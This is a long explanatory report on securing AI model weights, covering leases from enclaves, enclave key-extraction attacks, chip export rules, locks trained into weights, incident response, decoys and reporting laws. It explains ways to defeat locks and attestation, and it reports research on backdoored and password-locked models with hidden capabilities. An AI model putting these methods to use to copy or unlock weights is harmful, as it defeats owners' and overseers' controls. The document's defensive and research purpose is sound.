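If Marrable revokes a customer's permission, the customer can keep using the model until the current lease runs out. An honest customer has to stop if Marrable's key service is down for longer than the time left on the lease. A longer lease therefore gives a revoked customer more time with the model and lets an honest customer keep working through longer outages.

The table compares three lease lengths for customers like the county. It assumes that each customer's machine checks one photograph a second and renews its lease only when it expires, and that different customers' leases expire at evenly spaced times. The figures are an original illustration.

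| Length of lease | Longest use after revocation | Photographs checked in that time | Customers stopped by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | One hour | 3,600 | All |
| One day | One day | 86,400 | 25% |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 2.6 million | Under 1% |

If leases last one hour, a key service outage stops every customer's model within an hour and keeps it stopped until the service returns. Hardly anyone notices an outage with 30-day leases, but a customer who stops paying has up to a month of free use. That may be long enough to distill the model, and Marrable could not revoke the distilled model.

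Renewing a lease before it expires lets customers keep running the model through short outages. If a customer renews a lease of length *L* every *I* hours, the lease always has between *L* − *I* and *L* hours left, so an outage shorter than *L* − *I* stops nobody. A customer who renews a one-day lease every 12 hours can keep running through any outage of less than 12 hours, including the six-hour one that stopped a quarter of the customers in the table. The longest use after revocation is still a day, but the average rises from 12 hours to 18.

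A one-day lease renewed every 12 hours suits the county. Marrable can shorten the lease later if it runs its key service in two places, because outages will then be rarer and customers will need less protection from them. If a customer's building has no internet connection, somebody has to carry in each renewal on a memory stick, so a month may be the shortest practical lease.

Petrie's figures fall between these. Licences should last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore a broken connection or send the licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. One of the paper's estimates assumes two licences a day for each block, and the variant without cryptography uses about one a month.

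An outage can also be permanent. If Marrable went bankrupt and its key service shut down, every customer would lose the model within one lease, and nobody could undo that unless another party held the keys. Petrie describes the same danger for chips. If someone destroyed all the authorizer's keys, every chip would stop permanently, so the authorizer should keep encrypted backups in several places. If someone stole the keys, they could license any chip without limit, so several independent parties should have to sign together, and different batches of chips should have different keys. These precautions conflict, because each extra backup is another place the keys could be stolen from, and each extra signer could leave the chips without licences by refusing to sign or losing its share of the key.

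### How a lease fails

A lease controls only weights that stay encrypted. Anyone who gets an unencrypted copy can run the model without contacting the key service. Wang and colleagues make this point about enclaves in general, which protect the place where a model runs but not copies that have left it.

Unencrypted weights can end up outside the enclave in ordinary ways. The approved program may have a bug that writes part of its memory to a disk. An engineer may keep an unencrypted copy because it loads faster, as Marrable's engineers did. An old backup may date from before the company started encrypting. Leasing the new model would not disable the weights that the intruder already has. A lock trained into the weights, so that a copy performs badly without a secret, is meant to protect copies outside the enclave too.

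Researchers have also broken the enclaves themselves. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from enclaves on fully updated Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. They showed that the attack also undermined the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips. Other researchers published related attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves that autumn.

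Someone who has an attestation key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. Marrable's key service would accept the valid signature and approved fingerprint and send the decryption key to a machine whose operator can read everything on it. Refusing the next request would not help, because the operator would already have the weights.

Intel and AMD answered that they had not designed these protections to withstand people with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for Google, which keeps its enclaves in its own guarded buildings and is more likely to be attacked over the network. It is a serious problem for Marrable, because the county keeps the server. The county is unlikely to attack it, but Marrable should not count on an enclave to stop a competitor who rents the model from copying it. If Marrable learned which chips' keys had leaked, its service could refuse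 those chips, which would protect the next version of the model.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring security measures for exported AI chips, though not an off-switch. The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. American rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and traders evade them by legally importing chips into a third country, such as Malaysia, then relabelling and reshipping them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China over three months.

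Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version published by Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that exporters could satisfy this version with inspections, legal declarations or location trackers. The office expected the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

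Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, then proposed adding the measure to the House's annual defence bill. The amendment covers AI data centre chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries, and exempts chips inside the United States. Within a year of the amendment becoming law, each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country under an American arms embargo or another country the Commerce Department names.

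The amendment accepts several mechanisms. Inspectors can visit the approved site and count the chips. An American company that keeps secure control of the chips can certify that it has them all. The amendment calls this an "attestation", but it is a company's declaration, unlike the signed proof that a chip produces. The amendment also accepts *ping-based location verification*, and the department may accept other methods that work equally well. The department may also keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and require exporters to report chips they can't account for.

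Location checks by ping use the chip's ability to prove its identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds over fibre. A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away, since network congestion also causes delay. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the technology already had commercial uses, and researchers have demonstrated it on H100 chips.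 Like key release, it is vulnerable to anyone who extracts a chip's signing key, because they could answer in the chip's name from a computer beside the server.

None of this stops a smuggled chip from working. The amendment states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Critics of the 2025 Senate bill had thought its call to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips could lead to a kill switch, and the new wording seems intended to reassure them.

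The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the department from requiring one, and it leaves the department's other export powers untouched. It also orders a further study, two years after the law takes effect, of methods for preventing tampering and "unauthorized use". The department could then require stronger mechanisms. A future secretary who wanted licensed chips would have to find authority elsewhere, but could cite the study.

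In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported a plan to add the bill to the Senate's defence bill with two other measures on chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) confirmed in November that the Senate's text included all three. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed to enter the final package. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little. As of December 4, both chambers still had to pass the package. They have done so every year for half a century, so the measure was likely to become law.

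The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the original bill's location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. This objection is weaker against the later version, which would let exporters choose inspections instead of adding anything to the chip.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

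Nvidia designs most of the chips in question and has opposed remote disabling more prominently than any other company. Its best-known statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, came after China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chips contained backdoors. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* attributes the statement to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make it, since it needed to reassure Chinese buyers and discourage American lawmakers, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

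Reber's main objection is that a switch built into every chip is a *single point of failure*, a weakness that can bring down the whole system. Hackers who found the switch could disable chips that run hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic lights. In 2013, the wireless industry made a similar objection to permanent kill switches for phones.

Petrie's design partly answers this objection. It has no off command for a hacker to send, and an attacker who defeated one block would gain little. But all the chips would depend on the authorizer's keys and on a working connection to it, so the single point of failure would move from the chip to the authorizer. Petrie proposes backups, shared signatures and separate keys for each batch, which shows how much would depend on guarding the authorizer well. The examples of scanners and radar are less persuasive, because Petrie's proposal concerns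 AI accelerators and the Chip Security Act covers only chips for data centres.

Reber also recalls the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted conversations but let the government get the keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws. The comparison is imperfect because Clipper was built to let the government read people's messages, while a licence lets a chip run without revealing what it is calculating. But both give an authority power over equipment that other people have bought, and buyers abroad may distrust such equipment however well it works.

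Some supporters of a switch point to phones, which owners can lock and erase remotely. Reber replies that those features are optional software under the user's control, whereas a switch in a chip would be permanent and controlled by somebody else. Reber compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The distinction holds for the lock on a personal iPhone, which its owner can turn off. It is less true of phones that belong to employers, or that lenders can lock when a borrower stops paying. People accept that control as a condition of getting the phone, and the county would accept Marrable's lease on the same basis. Nvidia's objection doesn't apply to the lease, which disables a model but leaves the chip working. Nvidia's own enclaves and attestation make this arrangement possible.

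Nvidia has moved toward tracking its chips, though not toward disabling them. An industry group it belongs to had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers install on their own servers, it described the service as optional and repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that foreign *neoclouds*, companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use the software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

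Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips, and the company will also inspect some sites in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software lets Nvidia verify a chip's identity and location when American export officials carry out a check. Nvidia hasn't announced any penalties for customers who refuse. A smuggler could presumably remove the software or keep the chip offline, and the chip would still work. The missing reports might alert Nvidia, which could then tell the authorities where the chip was last seen.

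## Locks trained into the model itself

The lease that Marrable could offer the county protects the weights only while they stay encrypted, so some researchers try to build the lock into the weights themselves. They alter the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key or on a particular device. A thief could read all the weights and still have a model that mostly gives wrong answers. Unlike a check in the surrounding software, this lock would remain if the thief loaded the weights with a different program.

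### A key that belongs to one device

A *backdoor* is a model's trained response to a hidden signal, called a trigger. Attackers use backdoors to make a model misbehave when the trigger is present. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reverse this in *Authority Backdoor*, so that the model behaves properly only when the trigger is present.

The trigger is a three-by-three-pixel pattern that the authorized device adds to every image. The device derives it from a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. The trigger is therefore specific to one chip, so a thief who copies the model file doesn't get it.

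Training uses two sets of images. Images with the trigger carry their correct labels, and plain images carry random wrong ones, so a plain photograph of a truck might carry the label "frog". Training then minimizes

loss = error on triggered images (against correct labels) + λ × error on plain images (against wrong labels),

where a larger λ pushes the model harder to fail without the trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested four image-recognition networks on four public image datasets. They did not test any language models. The table shows the percentage of images that one of the networks, ResNet-18, classified correctly.

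| | CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94.2 | 76.4 | 99.1 | 56.3 |
| Locked, with trigger | 94.1 | 69.9 | 98.6 | 53.0 |
| Locked, without trigger | 6.0 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Locked, after attack with a substitute trigger | 94.3 | 68.4 | 97.6 | 14.1 |
| Hardened lock, with trigger | 78.5 | Not reported | 62.8 | 18.5 |
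| Hardened lock, without trigger | 14.3 | Not reported | 14.6 | 12.2 |
| Hardened lock, after the same attack | 14.2 | Not reported | 14.2 | 12.9 |

The basic lock barely reduces accuracy for the rightful user, except on CIFAR-100. It also doesn't disable the model completely. Without the trigger, the locked model still gets 13.7% of CIFAR-100 right, compared with 1% for guessing.

Existing tools for finding backdoors restored no more than 37% accuracy. But an attacker who knew about the lock and had correctly labelled images could find a substitute trigger that restored nearly all the accuracy on three of the four image collections. The locked model still had its full ability, so the attacker only needed to find a pattern that activated it.

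Yang and colleagues responded by training the model on images with heavy random noise, which makes its answers provably stable against small changes to an image. The attack then gained almost nothing on this network, but the rightful user also lost a lot of accuracy. The hardened model misreads more than a third of traffic signs even with the trigger, and on Tiny ImageNet the trigger raises accuracy by only about six percentage points. The paper describes the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 as modest, but the other two models are too inaccurate for most customers.

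The proof covers changes to the image, but not changes a thief makes to the weights. The paper reports one small test of retraining, with 100 images, in which accuracy without the trigger barely changed and stayed below 1%. A thief could use far more data, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a thief could label a few thousand more in a week.

A device key is also only as secure as the hardware fingerprint it comes from. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested a fingerprint based on how many clock cycles a graphics chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 gave the same count, so a model locked to one would open on the other. The count also has at most 20 binary digits, or about a million possible values. Clifford and colleagues consider physically unclonable functions much stronger, but warn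 that none of their locks provides security on its own.

### A lock that survives updates

Owners keep retraining their models, which can erase a lock. Wang and colleagues, who argued that an enclave doesn't protect copies outside it, designed a lock called AdaLoc to survive these updates.

AdaLoc needs no special training to lock a model. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, takes the top 5% as the key, and sets their weights to zero in the file that customers receive. The key stays in a secure enclave. When the owner updates the model, training uses the usual loss on the new data but changes only the key weights. Because the other 95% stay the same, the lock remains in place and customers don't have to download the whole model again.

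For Marrable's 40-gigabyte model, the key would be about 2 gigabytes. That would fit in a server's enclave but is far too big for the roughly 10 megabytes that many phones and small devices set aside for theirs.

In the main test, the researchers locked an image network trained on handwritten digits and then updated it to recognize clothing and everyday objects. After the update to CIFAR-100, it scored 88.9% with the key and 1.0% without. With three earlier locks, the network still scored between 76% and 87% without a key after the same update.

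The comparison slightly favors AdaLoc, because AdaLoc survives by restricting which weights the owner may change, while a thief can retrain all of them. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack separately, giving the attacker up to 20% of the training data. The attacker recovered at most 28.3% accuracy on clothing images, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, against about 90% for authorized users.

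These results are surprisingly low, since an ordinary network that anyone can download, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, should classify far more than 26.6% correctly. The lock may make a stolen file worse than a free one, which would be excellent for the owner, but the attack is at least as likely to have been weak. The researchers didn't run new tests of distillation or added components, and they leave attackers who exploit how AdaLoc chooses its key to later work.

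The paper also cites an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to reconstruct the missing weights. That is little reassurance, because a thief doesn't have to recover the original weights if others would make the model work.

AdaLoc has been tested on modest language models. Removing the key cut BERT's accuracy at sorting news into four categories from 87.2% to 25.3%, about the same as guessing. Wang and colleagues did not test models that write text, and suggest that those models' abilities may be spread too widely for a small key to control.

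### Permission for every question

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a design whose name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. A customer holds the model and runs it on their own computer, but each question needs its own permission from the owner. The exchange has three steps:

1. The customer's computer turns the question into a short code and sends the code to the owner.
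2. The owner, if willing, signs the code with a secret key that never leaves the owner's server.
3. The customer gives the model both the question and the signature. With a valid signature, the answer must be almost the same as the original model's. Without one, it must be clearly worse.

Each signature is valid for only one question, so a customer can't reuse an old one for a new question. The owner can cut a customer off by no longer signing their questions.

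Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfect. A customer with unlimited permissions and computing power could always collect enough answers to rebuild the model, which is distillation again. For a customer with a limited budget, they show that the number of answers needed for a copy is at most about

*N* = *C* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*²,

where *ε* is the copy's average error, *δ* the chance that the attempt fails, *d* a measure of the model's complexity and *C* a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. An owner should therefore cap the number of permissions, though the formula doesn't give *C* and so can't tell Marrable what its cap should be.

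They also prove that the design is possible in principle, using a method that scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. That method is far too slow for large models. Another option is to compute on data that stays encrypted, which they estimate is 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. A reply that normally takes two seconds would take between half an hour and more than two days. Ordinary software scrambling is fast, but a determined expert can undo it. Secure enclaves would work, but they require trusting hardware makers, as key release already does.

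The version they built, OML 1.0, answers without requiring permission, so there are no figures for its accuracy with and without permission. They trained secret question-and-answer pairs into Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, so that an owner can recognize the model later and penalize a host who broke the licence. Cheng (2025) calls this version an instantiation "without Loyalty" in *OML*, a set of slides on the same work, and says that nobody can take back access once a host has the model.

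### What it costs to retrain a stolen model

None of the three designs has been tested as a lock on a large language model that writes text. In each case the important test is the same, because a thief who holds the weights can retrain them. The useful measure is

strength of the lock = cost of repairing the stolen model ÷ cost of building an equally good one without it.

Suppose a rival would have to pay inspectors $50,000 to label enough photographs to match Marrable's model (100,000 photographs at 50 cents each). If 500 photographs were enough to repair a stolen, locked copy, the repair would cost $250. The lock's strength, the ratio of the two costs, would be 0.005, so the lock would be little more than a nuisance. At a strength of 1, the thief would have gained nothing by stealing the file. These figures are invented and leave out computing costs, and none of the three papers reports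 the ratio.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that an attacker who can afford to train or distill a comparable model from scratch can ignore any lock. A lock therefore can't raise the attacker's cost much above the cost of building that model.

The best evidence on language models suggests that simple locks fall well short of that. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models with about 7 billion weights to do well at programming, mathematics and other tasks only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password:

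- On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it.
- A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples.
- Examples from one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some locked with a different password.
- Retraining never fully restored the models' ability to criticize faulty code.

Greenblatt and colleagues built these locks to test safety evaluations, not to resist a thief, but the results still show that repair can take little effort when the ability remains in the weights. Removing part of the weights may not make a model much safer, since Qwen2-1.5B regained nearly all its exam score after extreme compression and a little retraining. AdaLoc removes different information, so repair might take more effort, but this should be tested on a language model before anyone relies on the lock.

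More recent designs do target large language models. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles a model's internal calculations so that a request without a secret key gets a dummy reply. *LLA* (2025) shuffles values inside the model and puts the key in the chip that runs it. Both should be tested with the same comparison, in which a thief spends equal amounts on the locked file and on a free model and keeps the better one.

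Working at Apple, Sakamoto and colleagues made retraining take more computation by replacing parts of a language model with much deeper networks that give nearly the same answers. Running the model needs only one pass through these networks, but retraining has to store or recompute the result of every layer. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, retraining the locked version took at least 6.4 times as much computation as retraining the ordinary version to the same quality, and the locked version never reached the ordinary model's best result. The lock lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam from 40.3% to 36.8%.

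This lock would not have stopped Marrable's intruder, because anyone can run the model without a key. It might make a key-based lock harder to remove, though nobody has tested the two together. Undoing it takes about as much work as applying it did, and a thief who does so once can pass the unlocked model to everyone else.

### Why a trained lock is not a remote switch

When Marrable's inspector marked the stolen iPhone as lost, Apple's records changed and so did the phone's behaviour. A model with a trained lock has no such connection to its owner, who has to choose the lock before the file is stolen and cannot send the model a command afterwards. If the lock fails a year later, the owner may never find out.

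A leaked key is worse because it works permanently. AdaLoc's key is a file that anyone can copy once it has left the enclave. The trigger in *Authority Backdoor* is the same on every image, so someone who sees one prepared photograph could presumably identify it. *LoREnc* (2026) keeps the keys for its scrambled weights in protected hardware, but its threat model excludes direct leaks of those keys.

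Changing the key protects only later versions of the model. Marrable could update its model, issue a new AdaLoc key and stop serving the old version, but a thief with the old file and the old key could still run last month's crack-finder. Giving each customer a separate key, as *K-OTG* allows, doesn't solve this, because the owner would have to change the weights to reject one customer's key, and the thief would still have the unchanged copy.

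To allow revocation, a scheme would need permissions that expire, and it could never leave a customer with a complete, unlocked model. OML's signed questions would meet both conditions if someone could build a version that runs fast enough to use.

Combining AdaLoc with a lease is more practical. The county's enclave would hold the 2-gigabyte key, erase it each day and request it again from Marrable. The other 38 gigabytes could sit on an ordinary disk. Wang and colleagues leave rules for replacing and revoking keys to future work, so Marrable would have to design them.

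The county could still try to rebuild the missing part by recording the enclave's inputs and outputs. For a model split between protected and open parts, Cheng and colleagues estimate the cost of such copying as the price per question times the number of questions, plus the cost of training. Marrable could make copying harder by charging more or by capping the number of photographs. But a server that checks one photograph a second gets through a million in under 12 days, so a cap low enough to prevent copying might also stop the county from inspecting its bridges.

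## Reporting a stolen model and tracing its copies

Marrable could refuse to renew the county's lease on a new model, but the intruder's copy of the old model has no lease. Marrable can still stop the intruder from taking more, warn the people who need to know, and try to get the copy deleted if it turns up with someone identifiable. The first hours matter because much of this depends on logs that a busy server overwrites within weeks.

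### What to do, in order

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls that many American organisations follow. Its control for incidents, reproduced in NIST Mapper's *Incident Handling (IR-4)*, covers preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. Responding to a model theft also involves searching for copies, because restoring the company's systems doesn't make the stolen file secret again.

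Detecting the theft is the hardest step because, as SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original. The evidence is in the network and login records. The crack-finding server normally sends out short reports, but on that Tuesday it sent 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, under the account of a contractor who had left in the spring. An alert on the large upload or the old account would have revealed the theft, though perhaps not in time to stop it, since the copy takes under six minutes on a fast line. Limiting the server's uploads to 10 megabits per second would have stretched that to almost nine hours.

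Marrable should then take the server off the internet and close the contractor's account. If the transfer is still running, this leaves the thief with only part of the model, which may be of little use. Marrable should leave the server switched on, because turning it off erases its working memory, which may hold the intruder's programs.

Marrable should next use a computer the intruder hasn't touched to replace all the passwords and keys stored on the server, since anyone who controlled the server could have read them.

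Before anyone cleans the server, Marrable should copy the logs to storage the intruder can't reach and make a complete image of the disk. It should also keep the exact version of the weights that the intruder took, with its date, because any later comparison needs it. A company that retrains every month and keeps only the latest version would have nothing to compare. American agencies give similar advice about preserving weights and computing environments in their October 2026 guidance on agents that act without instructions, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

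Marrable then notifies its lawyers, the police, its insurer and any clients whose data the intruder could have read. It tells the lawyers first because a court can sometimes order a surprise seizure, and a public announcement would give the thief time to hide another copy.

The search for copies can take months. Staff would look through model-sharing sites, criminal marketplaces and rivals' new products, test anything suspicious, and then choose a legal remedy. Models have no equivalent of the IMEI check that phone networks run on every handset that connects.

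### Decoys, and what Security Level 3 adds

A company can improve its chances of noticing a theft by leaving out a file that nobody has an honest reason to open. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy that reports its own use:

1. An engineer asks an alert service for an internet address that nobody else uses.
2. The engineer adds a few lines of code to a model file in Pickle, an older format that can run code when a program loads it.
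3. The file goes into private storage under a tempting name, such as "super_secret_model".
4. If someone loads it, the code looks up the address. The service sees the lookup and alerts the engineer, along with a note of where the decoy had been.

The model still loads and works, so the thief may notice nothing. False alarms are rare if the engineer places the file well, and the file needs almost no upkeep. But the alarm goes off when someone loads the file, not when they copy it, so Marrable might not hear about Tuesday's theft until the following week. Like any hidden code that contacts the owner, the alarm also fails on a machine with no internet connection. A lone Pickle file might also make a careful thief suspicious.

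Marrable could avoid these problems by having its storage system raise an alert whenever anyone reads the decoy. That alarm works with any file format and doesn't depend on the thief's software. Both kinds of alarm fail if the intruder takes the real weights without opening the decoy.

Decoys can also help to prove a theft. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172* explains that an organisation can plant data that proves somebody took it if it later appears elsewhere. Marrable might leave out an old crack-finder trained to mistake a particular painted symbol for a crack. If a rival's product makes the same mistake, that is evidence that the rival copied the model. The NIST guidance in myctrl.tools' *SC-26 Decoys* suggests consulting lawyers before using decoys, which seems wise for a decoy that runs code on a stranger's computer.

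In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out a much larger programme. RAND (2024) had proposed five security levels for model weights, the lowest enough to stop amateurs and the highest meant to stop the most capable governments. Level 3 is for defending against organised criminals and insiders. The programme has 262 controls, adapted from the NIST catalogue, against 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

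For detection and response, the starting point in that catalogue is the incident-handling control. It requires a company to have a working capability for each stage of incident handling, coordinate it with its business continuity plans, and use lessons from real incidents to update its procedures, training and tests. A written plan that nobody has practised would not be enough. The catalogue also contains the control on decoys.

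The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced AI models, lists more specific measures. Companies that sign the code agree to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights and to set up alerts for when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. They also agree to install intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices and have a security team watch the alerts. The outside attacker described in the code has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million, similar to the criminal gang RAND describes.

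A sixty-person company couldn't realistically run 262 controls. RAND's shorter 2024 list would help Marrable more. In it, RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Closing the contractor's account in the spring would have been a good start.

### Who has to report a theft

California and New York laws and the EU code all cover stolen weights, but they differ on whether a theft must be reported before it harms anyone. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act also has a reporting clause.

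| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act |
| Is theft of weights alone reportable? | No, only if it results in death or bodily injury | No, same condition | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
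| What the public learns | Reports stay confidential; anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Reports stay confidential; anonymized annual summary from 2028 | No routine publication |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, to report a "critical safety incident". The definition includes unauthorized access to weights, or their removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". It also includes harm from a *catastrophic risk*. This harm can be purely financial if it exceeds $1 billion, but it must come from one of a few listed causes, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

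Suppose criminals steal a frontier model in March and its developer notices two days later. In June the criminals use it in an attack on a hospital that injures patients, and in September the developer learns that its model was involved. Under the EU code, the first report would be due in March. In California, the 15 days would apparently start in September, and if the developer never learned this, it would have nothing to report. A company that doesn't look for its stolen model is therefore less likely to have to report it.

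California and New York also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a theft that makes an injury likely but hasn't caused one doesn't seem to qualify.

The New York legislature first passed a broader test in 2025, which covered the theft of weights itself if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the final deal largely followed California's language but kept the 72-hour deadline. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

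The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that it happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it did. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

Neither state tells the public much about reported incidents. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the text of its reporting section at Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that they may first be redacted to protect what companies describe as trade secrets. The office must also write an annual summary without company names. The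 first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The EU code counts the "exfiltration" of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised person, or by the model itself, so an intruder who only looked at the weights could trigger a report. The first report is due within five days, updates at least every four weeks after that, and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. A company can treat an incident as resolved once it has corrected the harm "if possible" and dealt with the related risks, so it could presumably do this while a thief still had the model.

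The code covers only the most advanced models, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that it leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A company might therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a theft that caused no harm, although the code's explicit mention of weights makes that argument weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models, including by recalling one. A recall can take a model off the market, but it would not remove a thief's copy that was never sold there.

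Companies have reason to prefer the American test because early reports are often wrong, and a leaked description of how an intruder got in could help the next one. Keeping reports confidential largely addresses the second concern. For stolen weights, the EU's test is better because nobody can recall the file, and an early warning is the main thing a government can use, for example to alert hospitals.

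Marrable has no duty under any of these rules, because its crack-finder is far too small and performs only one task. Marrable may still have to notify clients under its contracts, or a data-protection regulator if the server held personal information.

### Recognising a copy

A matching *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the whole file, confirms that a file is an exact copy of the stolen model. Altering a single weight changes the hash, so the owner usually needs another test.

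Testing how a suspected copy behaves gives weaker proof. In a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that no amount of testing can establish what a file is, only how it behaves. The paper advises companies to check the signatures of downloaded models first. The owner of a stolen model has an advantage over these companies because it can plant unusual behaviour in the model in advance and look for it later.

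#### Secret questions

A planted behaviour of this kind is called a *fingerprint*. OML, for example, trained secret question-and-answer pairs into Mistral-7B. Marrable could use photographs instead, teaching its model to answer "bird's nest" when a photograph contains a certain pattern of dots. It could then test a rival's product by sending it such photographs, without seeing the rival's weights.

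The error rate depends on how many questions the owner asks and how many matches it demands. If an unrelated model gives the secret answer to each question with probability *p*, the chance that it matches at least *k* out of *n* by accident is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, added up from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *n*. The same formula gives the chance of catching a real copy if *p* is instead the share of secret answers that survived the thief's retraining. The following figures are an original illustration. They assume that an innocent model gives each secret answer 1% of the time and that the questions are independent.

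| | 20 questions, at least 5 matches | 200 questions, at least 12 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accusing an innocent model | About 1 in 700,000 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| Chance of catching a copy that kept half the answers | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of catching a copy that kept a tenth | 4% | 98% |

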